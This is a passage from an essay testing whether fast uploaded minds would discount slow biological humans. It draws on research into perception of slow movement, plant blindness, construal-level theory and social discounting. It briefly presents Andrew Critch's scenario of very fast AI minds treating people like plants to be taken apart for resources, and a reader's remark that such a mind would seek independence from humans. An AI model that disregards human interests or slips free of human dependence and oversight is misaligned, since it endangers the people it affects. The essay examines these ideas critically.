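Professional officials may be harder to sway than ordinary viewers. Mather and Breivik asked 80 elite English football officials to judge 60 incidents from foreign leagues, some at normal speed and some at quarter speed. The officials called 54% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference well within chance. However, slow motion made incidents that had earned a yellow card look milder and those that had earned a red card look worse. Mather and Breivik also point out that the earlier football experiment relied on a single tackle.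 By contrast, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees were more likely to choose a heavier penalty after slow motion, though that study did not measure judgments of intent. Slowing the film thus seems to have a small effect on ordinary viewers and an uncertain one on experts.

These results seem to conflict with those from the robot films, where slower movement made things seem less intentional, but the viewers understood the slowness differently. People watching a slow robot assume that the robot itself is slow, while people watching a slowed replay know that the person acted at normal speed. An upload watching a human on live video is much more like the replay viewer, because she knows that his pace is ordinary and that hers has changed. If the comparison holds, she would tend to see his actions as more deliberate.

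Humans might not benefit from this. Intention is part of agency, and people usually assign more blame for a harmful act when they see more intention in it. Suppose the upload's brother says something cruel while she is listening live. His sentence takes her 50 minutes to hear, so she may feel that he had plenty of time to stop himself, even though she would know that he did not. The opposing view relies on this knowledge to correct her impression, but the speed labels suggest that the correction may be only partial.

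### From a slow walker to S = 1,000

The slowest of the robot and toy films ran at 0.07 of normal speed, which is what an observer at about S = 14 would see. The slow walkers in the street films correspond to an S of only two or three, and the slow-motion fouls to an S of 4. At S = 1,000, everything would look some 70 times slower than in the slowest film. We can't extrapolate from these results to S = 1,000, because people would barely appear to move. In 35 seconds, the length of the blob cartoon, a walker would move less than five centimetres. Most viewers would take the film for a photograph, and people don't assume that someone in a photograph can't think. A bias against odd movement might therefore disappear at that speed, or it might grow if people began to seem like plants, but no experiment has used films slow enough to show which would happen.

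An upload would also learn less from slowness than these students did. When one person on a busy street walks at a third of the usual pace, there is generally a reason, such as illness, age or low spirits. But all biological humans are equally slow to an upload at S = 1,000, so their slowness gives her no information about any one of them. She would also know some of them personally, whereas the students saw each walker for less than a minute and had no other information. Morewedge and colleagues speculate that slow walking contributes to prejudice against old people, but they did not ask anyone to judge an elderly relative.

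An upload's knowledge that humans have minds may protect humans less than one would hope. The students knew that the walkers had minds, and this seems to have kept them believing that the slow walkers were conscious and could be hurt, but they still rated those walkers as less able.

Lower ability is also the judgement an upload could best justify. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that slow walkers may have seemed inept because they took so long over something simple. By an upload's clock, a human takes months over a day's work, and in any joint task the human would contribute very little for each hour the upload put in. The upload could judge the human a poor colleague without being wrong about the human's mind. That judgement would lead the upload to neglect the human's interests only if the upload also cared less about less capable people. These experiments asked only for ratings, so they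 did not test whether people care less about those they think less capable. The closest evidence is Zhuzha's finding that students who liked a walker more also credited that walker with more agency, but their liking was unrelated to how much they thought the walker could feel.

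## How people regard plants and slow animals

Andrew Critch suggests that very fast minds might regard people the way people regard plants, which move too slowly for us to see. His argument is about AI in general, not uploads. He assumes these minds would be ten million times faster than ours, the ratio he gives for transistors to brain cells. To them, people would be nearly motionless objects, like plants or rocks, which they could take apart for fuel or carbon. Critch expects this to end badly because human civilization shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects.

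Most wild animals and insects are not slow, and a fly is quicker than a person, so slowness can't explain why people care so little about them. Plants are therefore the only item on Critch's list that bears on the argument about uploads.

Before he makes the comparison, Critch asks his listeners to watch a slow-motion film of people on a station platform. One reader calculated that the film was shot at 1,300 frames a second and plays at 50, which slows the scene about 26 times (S = 26). The people look almost frozen, but most of them are standing still anyway, waiting for a train. Critch's argument is about S = 10,000,000, far beyond the slowdown in the film he uses to give listeners a feeling for it.

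Other readers objected that thinking faster does not speed up the physical world. Moving a machine 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy, and a mind that needs human help has to wait for humans. One reply was that such a mind would then have a reason to make itself independent of humans. Another reader complained that the film presents AI as a human mind running quickly, when a real AI might categorize the world quite differently. That is a good objection to Critch's use of the comparison, but it does not apply to uploads, who would be human minds running quickly.

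A further reply is that people, unlike plants, can talk. A fast machine could talk to thousands of people at once and still consider each sentence with full attention. The speed that makes a person look still on live video also gives the machine plenty of time to think about what he says.

### The speed at which a person looks like a plant

A person walking at 1.35 metres a second appears to move at that speed divided by S. In *Plant awareness in the hand*, Guerra, Betti and colleagues (2024) filmed the pea plant in the table as it reached for a pole at an average of 0.006 millimetres a second. The figures for sloths and snails are rough because their speeds vary a good deal.

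| Speed factor | Walker's apparent speed | Time for one half-second step | Moves about as fast as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 52 mm a second | 13 seconds | a sloth |
| 1,000 | 1.35 mm a second | 8 minutes | a snail |
| 225,000 | 22 mm an hour | 31 hours | the pea plant |
| 1,000,000 | 5 mm an hour | 6 days | a quarter of the pea plant's speed |
| 10,000,000 | 0.5 mm an hour | 8 weeks | a fortieth of the pea plant's speed |

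At S = 1,000, a walking person would appear to move more than 200 times faster than a climbing plant. People would seem as slow as climbing plants only if S were in the hundreds of thousands, a speed that Hanson thinks uploads could reach but expects few to use. In a shorter statement of his argument, Critch gives a range of 100 to 1,000,000, and people would seem plant-like only in the upper part of it. At S = 100, a walker would appear to cover more than a centimetre every second, which is far faster than a plant moves.

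So for typical uploads, snails are a better comparison. This weakens the argument's most striking image, but it doesn't settle how uploads would feel, because people generally don't show much concern for snails either.

### How much people overlook plants

The biology educators Wandersee and Schussler introduced the term "plant blindness" in 1999. It covers failing to notice plants, failing to appreciate what they do, and thinking them inferior to animals. Some researchers now prefer "plant awareness disparity", because the older term uses a disability to name a fault. Both terms cover attention, knowledge and attitude, but most of the experiments concern attention.

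Balas and Momsen (2014), in *Attention “Blinks” Differently for Plants and Animals*, showed 24 students sequences of photographs at about a tenth of a second per photograph. Half the students watched for plants and half for animals. The animal group spotted 90% of their targets and the plant group 69%. The plant group also reported a plant in 12% of the sequences that had none, compared with 4% for the animal group. Other viewers, with unlimited time, recognised almost all the plant photographs. But the plant photographs showed foliage, with no close-ups of single flowers, and a mass of leaves may be harder to pick out at a glance than an animal with a clear outline.

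Some of the gap may come from a special alertness to animals. Hagen and Laeng (2017) found in *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* that people reported animals more accurately than man-made objects. If people notice animals better than everything else, they may notice plants no less well than man-made objects.

*At the roots of Plant Awareness Disparity (PAD)* (Guerra, Roccato and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run online with 154 adults. It included stones, which are even slower than plants. In one test, people saw seven, eight or nine copies of a tree, an animal or a mineral for a tenth of a second and typed how many there were. Their answers for trees were 0.27 of an item lower than for animals, about 3% of the number shown, and 0.14 lower than for minerals. Removing the colour made little difference. Turning the pictures upside down cut the gap between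 trees and animals to 0.08 and removed the gap between trees and minerals.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that recognising something as a plant affects how people process it, though they grant that their results don't rule out a purely visual cause. Either way, slowness is a poor explanation. Participants saw only still pictures, so a tree's slowness could have influenced them only through what they already knew. They knew that stones do not move at all, yet they undercounted stones less than trees.

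### Whether slowness is the cause

*Plant blindness* (Achurra, 2022) reviews some of the reasons botanists and educators have proposed for why people overlook plants: they are mostly green, they grow in masses that blend together, they have no faces, and most of their movements are too slow to see. It cites a survey of 162 students, who found movement the most interesting feature of animals. *Overcoming plant blindness in science, education, and society* (2019) adds that plants are mostly harmless and that people know little about them. It also mentions carnivorous bladderworts, whose traps close too fast for the eye to follow, so people can miss plant movements that are too fast as well as those that are too slow.

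Slowness plausibly contributes to people overlooking plants, but some communities overlook them less than others, even though plants are equally slow everywhere. Stagg and Dillon reviewed 326 studies in *Plant awareness is linked to plant relevance* (2022). Of these, 87 reported plant awareness disparity, nearly all from cities in rich countries. Another 109 described extensive knowledge of plants in rural communities that depended on wild resources, where the people who gathered the most wild plants knew the most about them. Stagg and Dillon found no firm evidence that the neglect is innate and attributed it to a lack of relevant experience.

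The two groups of studies used different methods, however. Researchers usually gave students in cities tests and questionnaires but interviewed villagers about the plants they used, and a villager who can name 200 plants might still do badly at spotting leaves in a tenth of a second. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people inevitably overlook slow things. It suggests that an upload's attention to biological humans would depend a good deal on how often she dealt with them.

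Knowing about plants is also different from caring about them. Someone may know every edible root in a forest because she digs them up. In *Do People Value Plants Over Non-Living Entities?*, Pizza and Thomas showed 153 adults a film of two people. One looked after a plant and knocked over a bucket, and the other did the reverse. The adults thought worse of the person who harmed the plant. They evidently had more regard for the plant than for the bucket, though they may have been objecting to the waste of a living thing or to someone who seemed likely to harm other things too.

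People also enjoy landscapes full of plants. *Vehicle avoidance* (2025), a study of visual attention, cites an earlier experiment in which such landscapes drew people's attention more than city views did. Someone can love a forest without caring about any particular tree in it, and an upload could be fond of the human world in the same way, as a place to visit. That fondness would give the human world as a whole some protection, but it would do little for a particular human whose interests conflicted with the upload's.

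### Time-lapse film as a test

Time-lapse film speeds up a plant's movements and changes nothing else about it. If people overlook or disregard plants because of their slowness, they should see more mind in a plant, or care more about it, after watching it move at a human pace.

*Plant Blindness and “Seeing” Vegetal Timescales* (Environmental History Now, 2024) suggests that a plant in a time-lapse film seems to want sunlight or something to hold on to. Many viewers would probably agree, but the essay doesn't measure this. Its example is the Hoels, a farming family in Richard Powers's novel *The Overstory*, who photograph a chestnut tree from the same spot every month. They notice no growth from one year to the next, but when a later generation flips through the stack of photographs, the tree surges upwards.

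The film of the pea plant comes from an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, who photographed the plant every three minutes for about six hours and compressed the pictures into 4.5 seconds, a speedup of roughly 4,800 times. They showed 32 adults films of the plant reaching for the pole, circling or standing still, along with films of a human hand making similar movements. During each film, they used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make a muscle in the viewer's hand twitch, and measured the twitch. It tends to be stronger when the brain's movement areas are active, as they often are when we watch somebody else act.

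The viewers' twitches were stronger than at rest when the plant circled or grasped, but not clearly stronger when it stood still. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the viewers may have been attributing a goal to the plant. But the increases barely passed the usual statistical threshold, and the twitches did not differ significantly between the moving plant and the still one. An ordinary human grasp, which should have been the easiest case, produced no increase. Viewers who scored higher on a questionnaire about the importance of plants had weaker twitches in nearly every condition, including when they watched a moving hand.

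A twitching muscle doesn't show whether the viewer thought the plant could feel anything. The questionnaire asked about topics such as oxygen and shade, and viewers filled it in only after the films, so it could not measure a change of attitude. In their later paper on counting trees, Guerra and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that speeding plants up increases people's appreciation of them, which is more than the experiment showed.

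A better test would show some people the film at normal speed and others the time-lapse version, then ask both groups whether the plant could suffer and whether they would pay to save it. It would also need a time-lapse film of something mindless, such as rising dough. If the dough also seemed to want something, the time-lapse would be creating the impression of purpose. Even from a large effect, we would learn mainly about observers who had doubted that what they were watching had a mind, and an upload watching a human would not start with that doubt.

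People can also believe in slow minds without seeing them on film. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, an article on the German psychologist Gustav Fechner, describes his view that plants have a psychic life. He published this view decades before anyone could watch a plant in time-lapse.

### Slow animals

Slow animals are a closer comparison than plants to how a fast upload would see humans, because they have brains and faces and people can see that they are alive without time-lapse footage. I know of no experiment that measures whether people care less about an animal because it is slow. In a survey by Morewedge and colleagues, people attributed the most mind to animals of middling speed, but the researchers did not ask how much people cared about the animals. That leaves everyday observation, which is weak evidence but enough to rule out a simple rule linking an animal's speed to how much people care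 about it.

Sloths are popular largely because they are slow. People keep tortoises as pets for decades and provide for them in their wills. When Lonesome George, the last known tortoise from the Galápagos island of Pinta, died in 2012, newspapers around the world reported it. His rarity explains most of the attention, but his slowness did not prevent it. A gardener devoted to her tortoise may still poison snails, but people also poison rats and cockroaches, which are quick.

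The gardener treats the two slow animals differently more because of the damage to her lettuces than because of their speed. A tortoise also has a name and a face she can recognise, and she may have known it since childhood. The same would be true of an upload's biological brother. People may even like an animal more for being slow if they take slowness for gentleness, but an upload who depended on a human to finish something might find it less endearing.

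People can also feel this kind of affection for an animal and still have little regard for it. Tourists like the wild sloths they pay to hold for photographs, but the handling frightens the animals and the trade takes them from the forest. An upload who found humans charmingly slow could be similarly careless with them. I find this a more believable way for a fast mind to behave badly than mistaking a person for a plant.

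### What survives of the comparison

Plants are slow, but they also have no brain, face or speech. Most people think plants feel nothing, and for them that is reason enough to mow a lawn without guilt. An upload would know that a human talks, makes plans and suffers, so if she gave his pain little weight, she would be discounting interests she knew he had, whereas people who mow lawns think the grass has no interests to discount.

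The philosopher Paco Calvo thinks plants may have subjective experience. In Now Assembly's *paco calvo*, he likens a plant before time-lapse photography to a patient with locked-in syndrome who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, unable even to blink to show that she is there. If he is right about plants, people have overlooked minds that were too slow to give a recognisable sign. Fast minds with no other evidence might make the same mistake about us. This is a worry about an AI that knew nothing of human life, but an upload knows from its own past that biological humans are conscious.

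Knowing that something has a mind does not guarantee that people will care much about it. If biologists proved that an oak suffers for weeks after it is felled, many people would be horrified, but some would probably go on buying oak tables, as people who believe that pigs suffer go on buying bacon. Pigs move and react about as fast as we do, however, so their treatment does not support the claim that slowness would lower an upload's regard for biological humans.

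The research on plants gives some support to a more modest prediction, that uploads might come to neglect humans even if everything they believed about human minds was true. City dwellers know that plants are alive and that people could not breathe without them, but they give them little attention because they seldom have to deal with a plant directly. A defender of the argument would still have to show that neglecting humans would lead uploads to discount them.

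Calvo's example of a locked-in patient also suggests a better comparison than any plant. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, paralysed by a stroke, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. Each word took about two minutes, some 300 times longer than in ordinary speech, which runs at around 150 words a minute. His assistant stayed until the book was finished, but it was her job, and one case proves little about how most people would behave. She also knew that Bauby was thinking as fast as she was, whereas an upload listening to her biological brother would know that he was thinking as slowly as he spoke.

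## Psychological distance and construal level

Premise 3 covers distance as well as slowness, and psychologists have studied distance far more. Much of their work tests construal-level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to publish in 1998. A construal is the way someone pictures a thing, and it can be concrete or abstract. Someone who thinks of a mobile phone as "a communication device" pictures it abstractly, keeping its purpose but leaving out its size. Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture things more abstractly the further away those things seem.

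Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, describe psychological distance as a feeling of how far something is from oneself, here and now. Something can be distant in time, in space, socially (it concerns a stranger, or someone very different) or in likelihood (it is imaginary or will probably never happen). They claim that all four kinds of distance make thinking more abstract, and that abstract thinking makes things seem further off.

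Trope and Liberman give a practical reason for thinking about distant things abstractly, which is that abstract features are less likely to change before one gets to the thing. Someone who means to contact a friend next year can rely on that goal, but not on a plan to send an email, because the internet might be down that day. They think the habit then spreads to cases where it serves no purpose. For example, students may know well in advance which room a guest lecture will be in, but the theory predicts that they will ignore the room's quality while the lecture is far off.

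### Tomorrow and next year

Liberman and Trope's first experiment, from 1998, shows how psychologists measure abstraction. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues describe the procedure, which they later repeated on a large scale, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025). Thirty-two people filled in a questionnaire about 19 everyday activities, such as locking a door. For each activity, they chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Half imagined doing the activities the next day, and half the next year. The researchers then counted how many abstract descriptions each person chose.

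The people who imagined next year chose more descriptions like "securing the house", with an effect size (d) of 0.92. That is a large effect, but 32 people are too few to estimate it precisely, and the data are consistent with anything from 0.18 to 1.66. The questionnaire also recorded only which wording people chose, so choosing "securing the house" doesn't show that a person cares less about the house.

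### Which distances separate an upload from a human

Slowness is not one of the four distances. A snail on the windowsill is slow, but it is real and close in time and space. Anyone who uses construal-level theory to argue that uploads would discount slow humans must therefore show that slowness creates one of these distances.

Temporal distance looks like the obvious candidate, but while it might make an upload vague about her brother's plans, it gives her no reason to be vague about his present state. At S = 1,000, an event nine hours away is about a subjective year ahead, so his afternoon would be roughly as distant for her as next year was for the people in the 1998 experiment. But if he is in pain now, his pain is happening now for her too, however slowly it unfolds.

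Trope and Liberman's reason for the link also fits this case badly. They say that people ignore details because details change, but by an upload's clock the details of a human life hardly change. If her brother puts on a green jumper at breakfast, he will still be wearing it a subjective year later. If he breaks a leg that takes six weeks to mend, it stays broken for 115 subjective years. She could learn such facts once and rely on them for a long time. She might still think of him abstractly out of a habit she formed as a human, but the habit would serve her less well than it did then.

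Physical distance matters even less. An upload's computer might be in the next street, and even if her brother lived on the far side of the planet, a signal travelling at the speed of light would make the round trip in just over two subjective minutes. She would then wait most of an hour for him to finish a sentence. Likelihood adds little psychological distance either, since he plainly exists, although she might doubt that a promise he made for next year would ever be fulfilled.

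Social distance is the strongest candidate. Psychologists usually create it in experiments by describing someone of a different age with different interests. An upload at S = 1,000 becomes 20 years older than her twin in about a week, and by then they might have few interests and no recent news in common. But a difference in experience separates them, and speed is only one possible cause. Someone who left her village at 18 and came back at 60 might feel the same distance from the people who stayed.

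A defender of the argument could reply that one kind of distance brings the others with it. Trope and Liberman describe an experiment in which people looked at photographs of landscapes, each with an arrow pointing to something near or far away. A word printed on the arrow suggested closeness ("tomorrow", "we", "sure") or distance ("year", "others", "maybe"). People responded faster when the word matched the arrow, as when "others" appeared on an arrow pointing far away. Trope and Liberman infer that all four distances share a common meaning. If so, a long wait for a human's reply might make him seem socially remote to the upload as well. But the experiment only timed how quickly people pressed keys. It did not show that a sister who has to wait for her brother's answer comes to think of him as a stranger.

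### Abstract thinking and moral concern

Even if uploads did think about humans more abstractly, they might not care less about them. "Relieving his pain" is a more abstract description than "changing the dressing on his leg", and if anything a better reason to do it. Moral principles are also abstract. Mårtensson explains in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* that some psychologists count values as high-level constructs because people treat them as general and as central to who they are. On that view, distance should make people think more about their principles.

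In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (2008), Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported four studies that seemed to support this. In one, people thought about a wrong, such as a family eating its dead dog, more in terms of moral principles and less in terms of the circumstances when they imagined it in the more distant future. In two others, people judged offensive acts more severely when they imagined them as more distant, either in time or socially. In the last, people admired good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, more when they imagined them as more distant in time. In 2009, Agerström and Björklund similarly found that people judged those who failed to help others more harshly when the failure was set in the distant future than when it was set in the near future.

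If these results held for uploads, distance would strengthen their moral convictions about humans. In *Near-Far Summary*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly concludes from construal-level theory that people are more idealistic about distant things, but also more deluded and hypocritical about them. An upload with these tendencies might hold high principles about the welfare of biological humans without acting on them.

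The results have not held up well. In 2012, Gong and Medin came to the opposite conclusion after five small studies with students at Northwestern University. In the first, they asked some students a series of questions about why they would look after their health, to make them think abstractly, and asked others how they would do it, to make them think concretely. The students then judged offensive acts, including the family's meal, and those who had been thinking abstractly were more lenient. In another study, abstract thinkers were also less impressed by good deeds. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original experiments on distance in time, and their 36 students were harsher about acts they imagined happening tomorrow than about the same acts a year away.

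Žeželj and Jokić tried to settle the disagreement with four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). They found no consistent effect of distance in time, but social distance did have the effect that Eyal and colleagues had reported. Social distance is also the kind most likely to separate uploads from humans, so this result matters most to the case for idealistic uploads, but it comes from one study.

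Some evolutionary psychologists expect people to condemn wrongs less when they are distant. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* explains their reasoning that condemning wrongdoers is risky, because they or their allies may retaliate, and benefits us mainly when it deters people who might otherwise harm us or our friends. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, researchers asked people to rate harmful acts, then to rate them again as if they had happened long ago or far away. Overall, people tended to condemn the remote acts less. Someone could therefore cite research to argue that distance makes judgement harsher, makes it milder or makes no difference.

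All these studies measured how people judge others' actions, not how much weight they give to others' interests. An upload who judged human misdeeds more harshly would not reassure the humans she judged, since she might well favour stricter rules for them. One who became more lenient about human wrongdoing would also take wrongs against human victims less seriously. Neither result shows whether an upload would give up anything to help a human.

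### A test in 27 countries

All of this rests on the claim that distance makes thinking more abstract. When psychologists combined the published experiments in 2015, they found a medium-sized effect. But Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) twice tried to repeat experiments in which people thought more abstractly about unlikely events, and found no effect either time. They used 115 and 120 people, where the original researchers had used 20 and 34. In Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack analysed nearly 4,000 statistical results from 200 articles and concluded that researchers had reported many more successes than their methods could honestly have produced. In 2022 he predicted that a large international test then in preparation would find effect sizes below 0.2.

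Calderon and colleagues ran that test, and fixed their method and analysis before collecting data. Ninety-five laboratories signed up and 78 supplied usable results, from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of just under 22, and 69% were women. Each took one of four tests, all using the questionnaire with paired descriptions of everyday activities. Two of the tests repeated published experiments. The researchers found no suitable experiments to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the same method for those. In the table, a positive effect size means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

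| Distance | Close version | Distant version | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new flat just outside one's own city | A new flat outside a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Someone of similar age and the same sex, with shared interests | Someone 20 years older or younger and of the other sex, with no shared interests | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
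| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving house | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only distance in time produced an effect in the predicted direction that was clearly above zero, and that effect was less than a tenth of the original size. On average, people who imagined next year chose about a third of a description more, out of 19, that was abstract. A researcher would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and the typical earlier experiment had 70.

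The result for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, because the abstract descriptions in the questionnaire tend to sound nicer than the concrete ones. "Securing the house", for example, makes someone sound responsible, while "putting a key in the lock" only describes a physical action. Participants chose the nicer descriptions more often for people like themselves. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006. The test therefore found no sign that people think more abstractly about those who are unlike them, but it did find that participants described such people a little less kindly. Although the researchers weren't looking for this second finding, it matters more to the argument about uploads, because favouring people like oneself is closer to moral regard than abstraction is.

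Participants rated the distant versions of each situation as much more remote than the close ones, with effect sizes from 0.98 to 1.98. The results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, so there is no sign of an effect that is strong in some countries and absent in others.

Other researchers repeated 20 published studies, chosen at random, for *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference in Budapest. Each repeat used two and a half times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate. The audit may be the more damaging of the two projects, because its studies were chosen at random and a defender cannot blame the choice of one questionnaire.

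In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, the theory's defenders reply to Calderon and colleagues. They object that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that some of the distance manipulations were weak or confusing. They also reanalyzed part of the data and ran a new experiment, and both showed an effect of distance in time.

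Inattention was a problem, since 17% of participants could not say afterwards what distance they had been asked to imagine. Excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08, but its interval then just included zero. Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that the effects depended on language. They concede that their questionnaire covers only some of what the theory means by abstraction, and they mention a revised version that may give larger effects for time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also questions some of the measurements, but it argues that researchers should revise the theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure.

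Defenders of construal-level theory may yet show that distance in time makes people think more abstractly. That would do little to support the argument about uploads, because a human's present suffering is not distant in time, and thinking about it more abstractly need not mean caring about it less. The argument would need distance to reduce concern directly, which Calderon and colleagues did not test and which could be true even if construal-level theory is false.

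### Who gets help

The most relevant measure of this kind comes from Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*. They asked students to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the dearest at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. The students then made a series of choices between money for themselves and money for the person at a given place on the list. From these choices Jones and Rachlin worked out how much each student would give up for that person. The amount fell quickly over the first few places and more slowly after that, following a simple rule:

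v = V ÷ (1 + k × N)

Here v is how much someone would give up for the person at place N, V is the starting amount, and k measures how steeply their generosity falls as N increases. The curve has the same shape as the hyperbolic rule for delayed benefits, with social distance in place of time.

Suppose an upload has V = 100 and k = 0.05. She would give up about 95 for the person at the top of her list, 67 for number 10 and 17 for number 100. If her brother were third, she would give up about 87 for him. If 40 fast friends then moved above him over the subjective decades, he would be number 43 and she would give up about 32. This could happen without any change in her feelings about slow people in general, and she might not notice that she had become less generous to him.

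This is a large drop, but it is less clear whether it counts as discounting human interests. The rule has no term for speed, so a human at number 10 gets the same as an upload at number 10, and a stranger who is not on the list can expect equally little whether fast or slow. Humans would lose as a group because fast minds, who can talk to one another all day, would fill most of the places near the top. An upload who gave less to her brother for this reason would be like a woman who gave less to hers because she had moved abroad and made new friends.

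The choices involved imaginary money, and it is risky to assume that all humans behave this way. In *Generalizability Is Not Optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) adapted the method for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia and found that social distance had no independent effect on generosity there, though it did among Americans. People also differ in how steeply their generosity falls with social distance, so the generosity of uploaded minds would depend heavily on who was chosen for uploading.

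A stronger argument for discounting is that people favour their own group even among strangers. In *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group, with an average effect size of 0.32. If uploads came to think of fast minds as "us" and biological humans as "them", a human stranger would probably get somewhat less help than an upload stranger with the same need. This would be discounting in the strict sense. But the experiments don't show which group an upload would identify with. People draw group boundaries along many lines, including nationality, religion and football clubs, and an upload could just as easily feel that she belonged with her family or her home town.

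### Miles, names and results

Physical distance seems to matter less than one might expect. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that we have as much reason to save a starving stranger on the other side of the world as a child nearby, but many readers felt they would respond very differently to the two. Nagel and Waldmann (2013) pointed out in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* that the nearby child usually differs in other ways. A bystander sees her directly, probably belongs to the same community and can be fairly sure of saving her. In five experiments that held such things constant, distance made no difference to how strongly people thought they ought to help.

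Two of these other differences would still count against humans. An upload would get her information about them through equipment, and she would wait a long time to see whether her help had worked. In *Too Far to Help*, Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2017) found that people are more willing to give to nearby causes partly because they expect their help to have more impact there. An upload might similarly hold back from helping humans because she doubted it would do much good, even if she didn't think they mattered less. If so, showing her that her help worked would benefit humans more than reminding her how close they were. Research on climate change gives this some support. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* notes that researchers have often suggested making climate change seem closer to get people to act, but that there is little evidence that this works on its own.

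People may also respond more to one named person than to a number. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants could donate up to five dollars of their payment to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. It would be bad for most biological humans, since an upload might know only a few of them by name and think of the other eight billion as a population.

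The identifiable victim effect now looks much weaker than it did. Lee and Feeley's 2016 review of the published experiments found an average correlation of only 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) tested about 1,000 people with much the same materials and found no difference between what they would give to Rokia and to victims described by statistics. The test was not an exact repeat, because participants said what they would give but gave no money. Even so, the claim that an upload would neglect unnamed humans needs better support than this effect.

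Closeness to the person in need has a more dependable influence, and it seems to affect what people do more than what they think is right. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas, some saying whether an action was acceptable and others whether they would do it. Their relationship to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they found acceptable. An upload might likewise still believe that a human stranger's pain matters as much as anyone's, yet pass over that stranger when choosing whom to help. Asking for her opinion of biological humans would therefore reveal little about how she would treat them.

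### What is left of premise 3

The evidence supports a narrower premise than the one the argument began with. Many people do less for people they have few ties to, and a faithful upload of such a person would start out doing the same. Speed does not directly affect this. A fast upload might care more about a biological human she worked with every day than about a slow upload she had never met.

A defender can still argue that speed matters indirectly. If a thousandfold difference in speed makes friendships hard to keep up, most humans will have few ties to fast minds, and fast minds will care less about them because of the ordinary preference for those close to us. But this argument rests on lack of contact and needs no special bias against slow or distant minds. It also makes premise 4 much harder to defend, because an upload's generosity would depend on the ties she brings from her earlier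 life. Her brother would start near the top of her list of people close to her. A human with no relatives or friends among the uploads would start on no one's list, so his treatment would depend greatly on whether uploads thought of biological humans as their own people.

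## How much a slow life counts when time runs at two rates

An upload could think of biological humans as her own people and still rank their needs below those of other uploads if she believed that suffering matters in proportion to how long it lasts for the sufferer. At S = 1,000, a pain lasting one calendar year lasts one year for a human and a thousand years for an upload.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), named this belief the principle of the subjective rate of time. Wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, they write, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say they are stating the principle, not arguing for it. By subjective duration they mean time at the mind's own rate, not a person's impression of how long something took. A bored man who thinks an hour was two hours has still had only one hour of boredom.

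### Two worked cases

Suppose one upload and 999 biological humans are in equally intense pain, and somebody can relieve either the upload or all the humans for one calendar hour. Helping the upload would prevent 1,000 subjective hours of pain, about six weeks, while helping the humans would prevent 999 hours in total. Anyone who accepts the principle and thinks that hours of pain add up across people should help the upload. If there were 1,000 humans, the two choices would be equally good. The same arithmetic applies to pleasure, so a calendar hour of music would give one upload as much enjoyment as it would give 1,000 people combined.

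In the second case, a rescuer can save only one life. A human with 40 years left would gain 40 subjective years. An upload with 40 calendar years left and no backup copy would gain 40,000 subjective years, the same as 1,000 such humans combined.

The upload comes out so far ahead because the pain and the remaining life are both measured out in clock time. Much of what happened to her would instead depend on her subjective time. A headache that lasted three subjective hours, for example, would be over in 11 seconds of clock time.

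| What is at stake | Subjective time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| An upload's pain while help is an hour away | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |
| An upload's headache that passes by itself | 3 hours | 11 seconds |
| A human's headache that passes by itself | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| The life of an upload with 40 calendar years left | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| The life of an upload with 40 subjective years left | 40 years | 15 days |
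| The life of a human with 40 years left | 40 years | 40 years |

Under the principle, the two headaches matter equally, and so do the last two lives. If clock time were the measure, the human's headache and the human's life would each count about a thousand times more than the upload's. The principle therefore protects uploads from humans who might dismiss 11 seconds of pain. It favours uploads over humans only when something outside the upload determines how long an experience or a life lasts in calendar time.

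### Why subjective time seems the right measure

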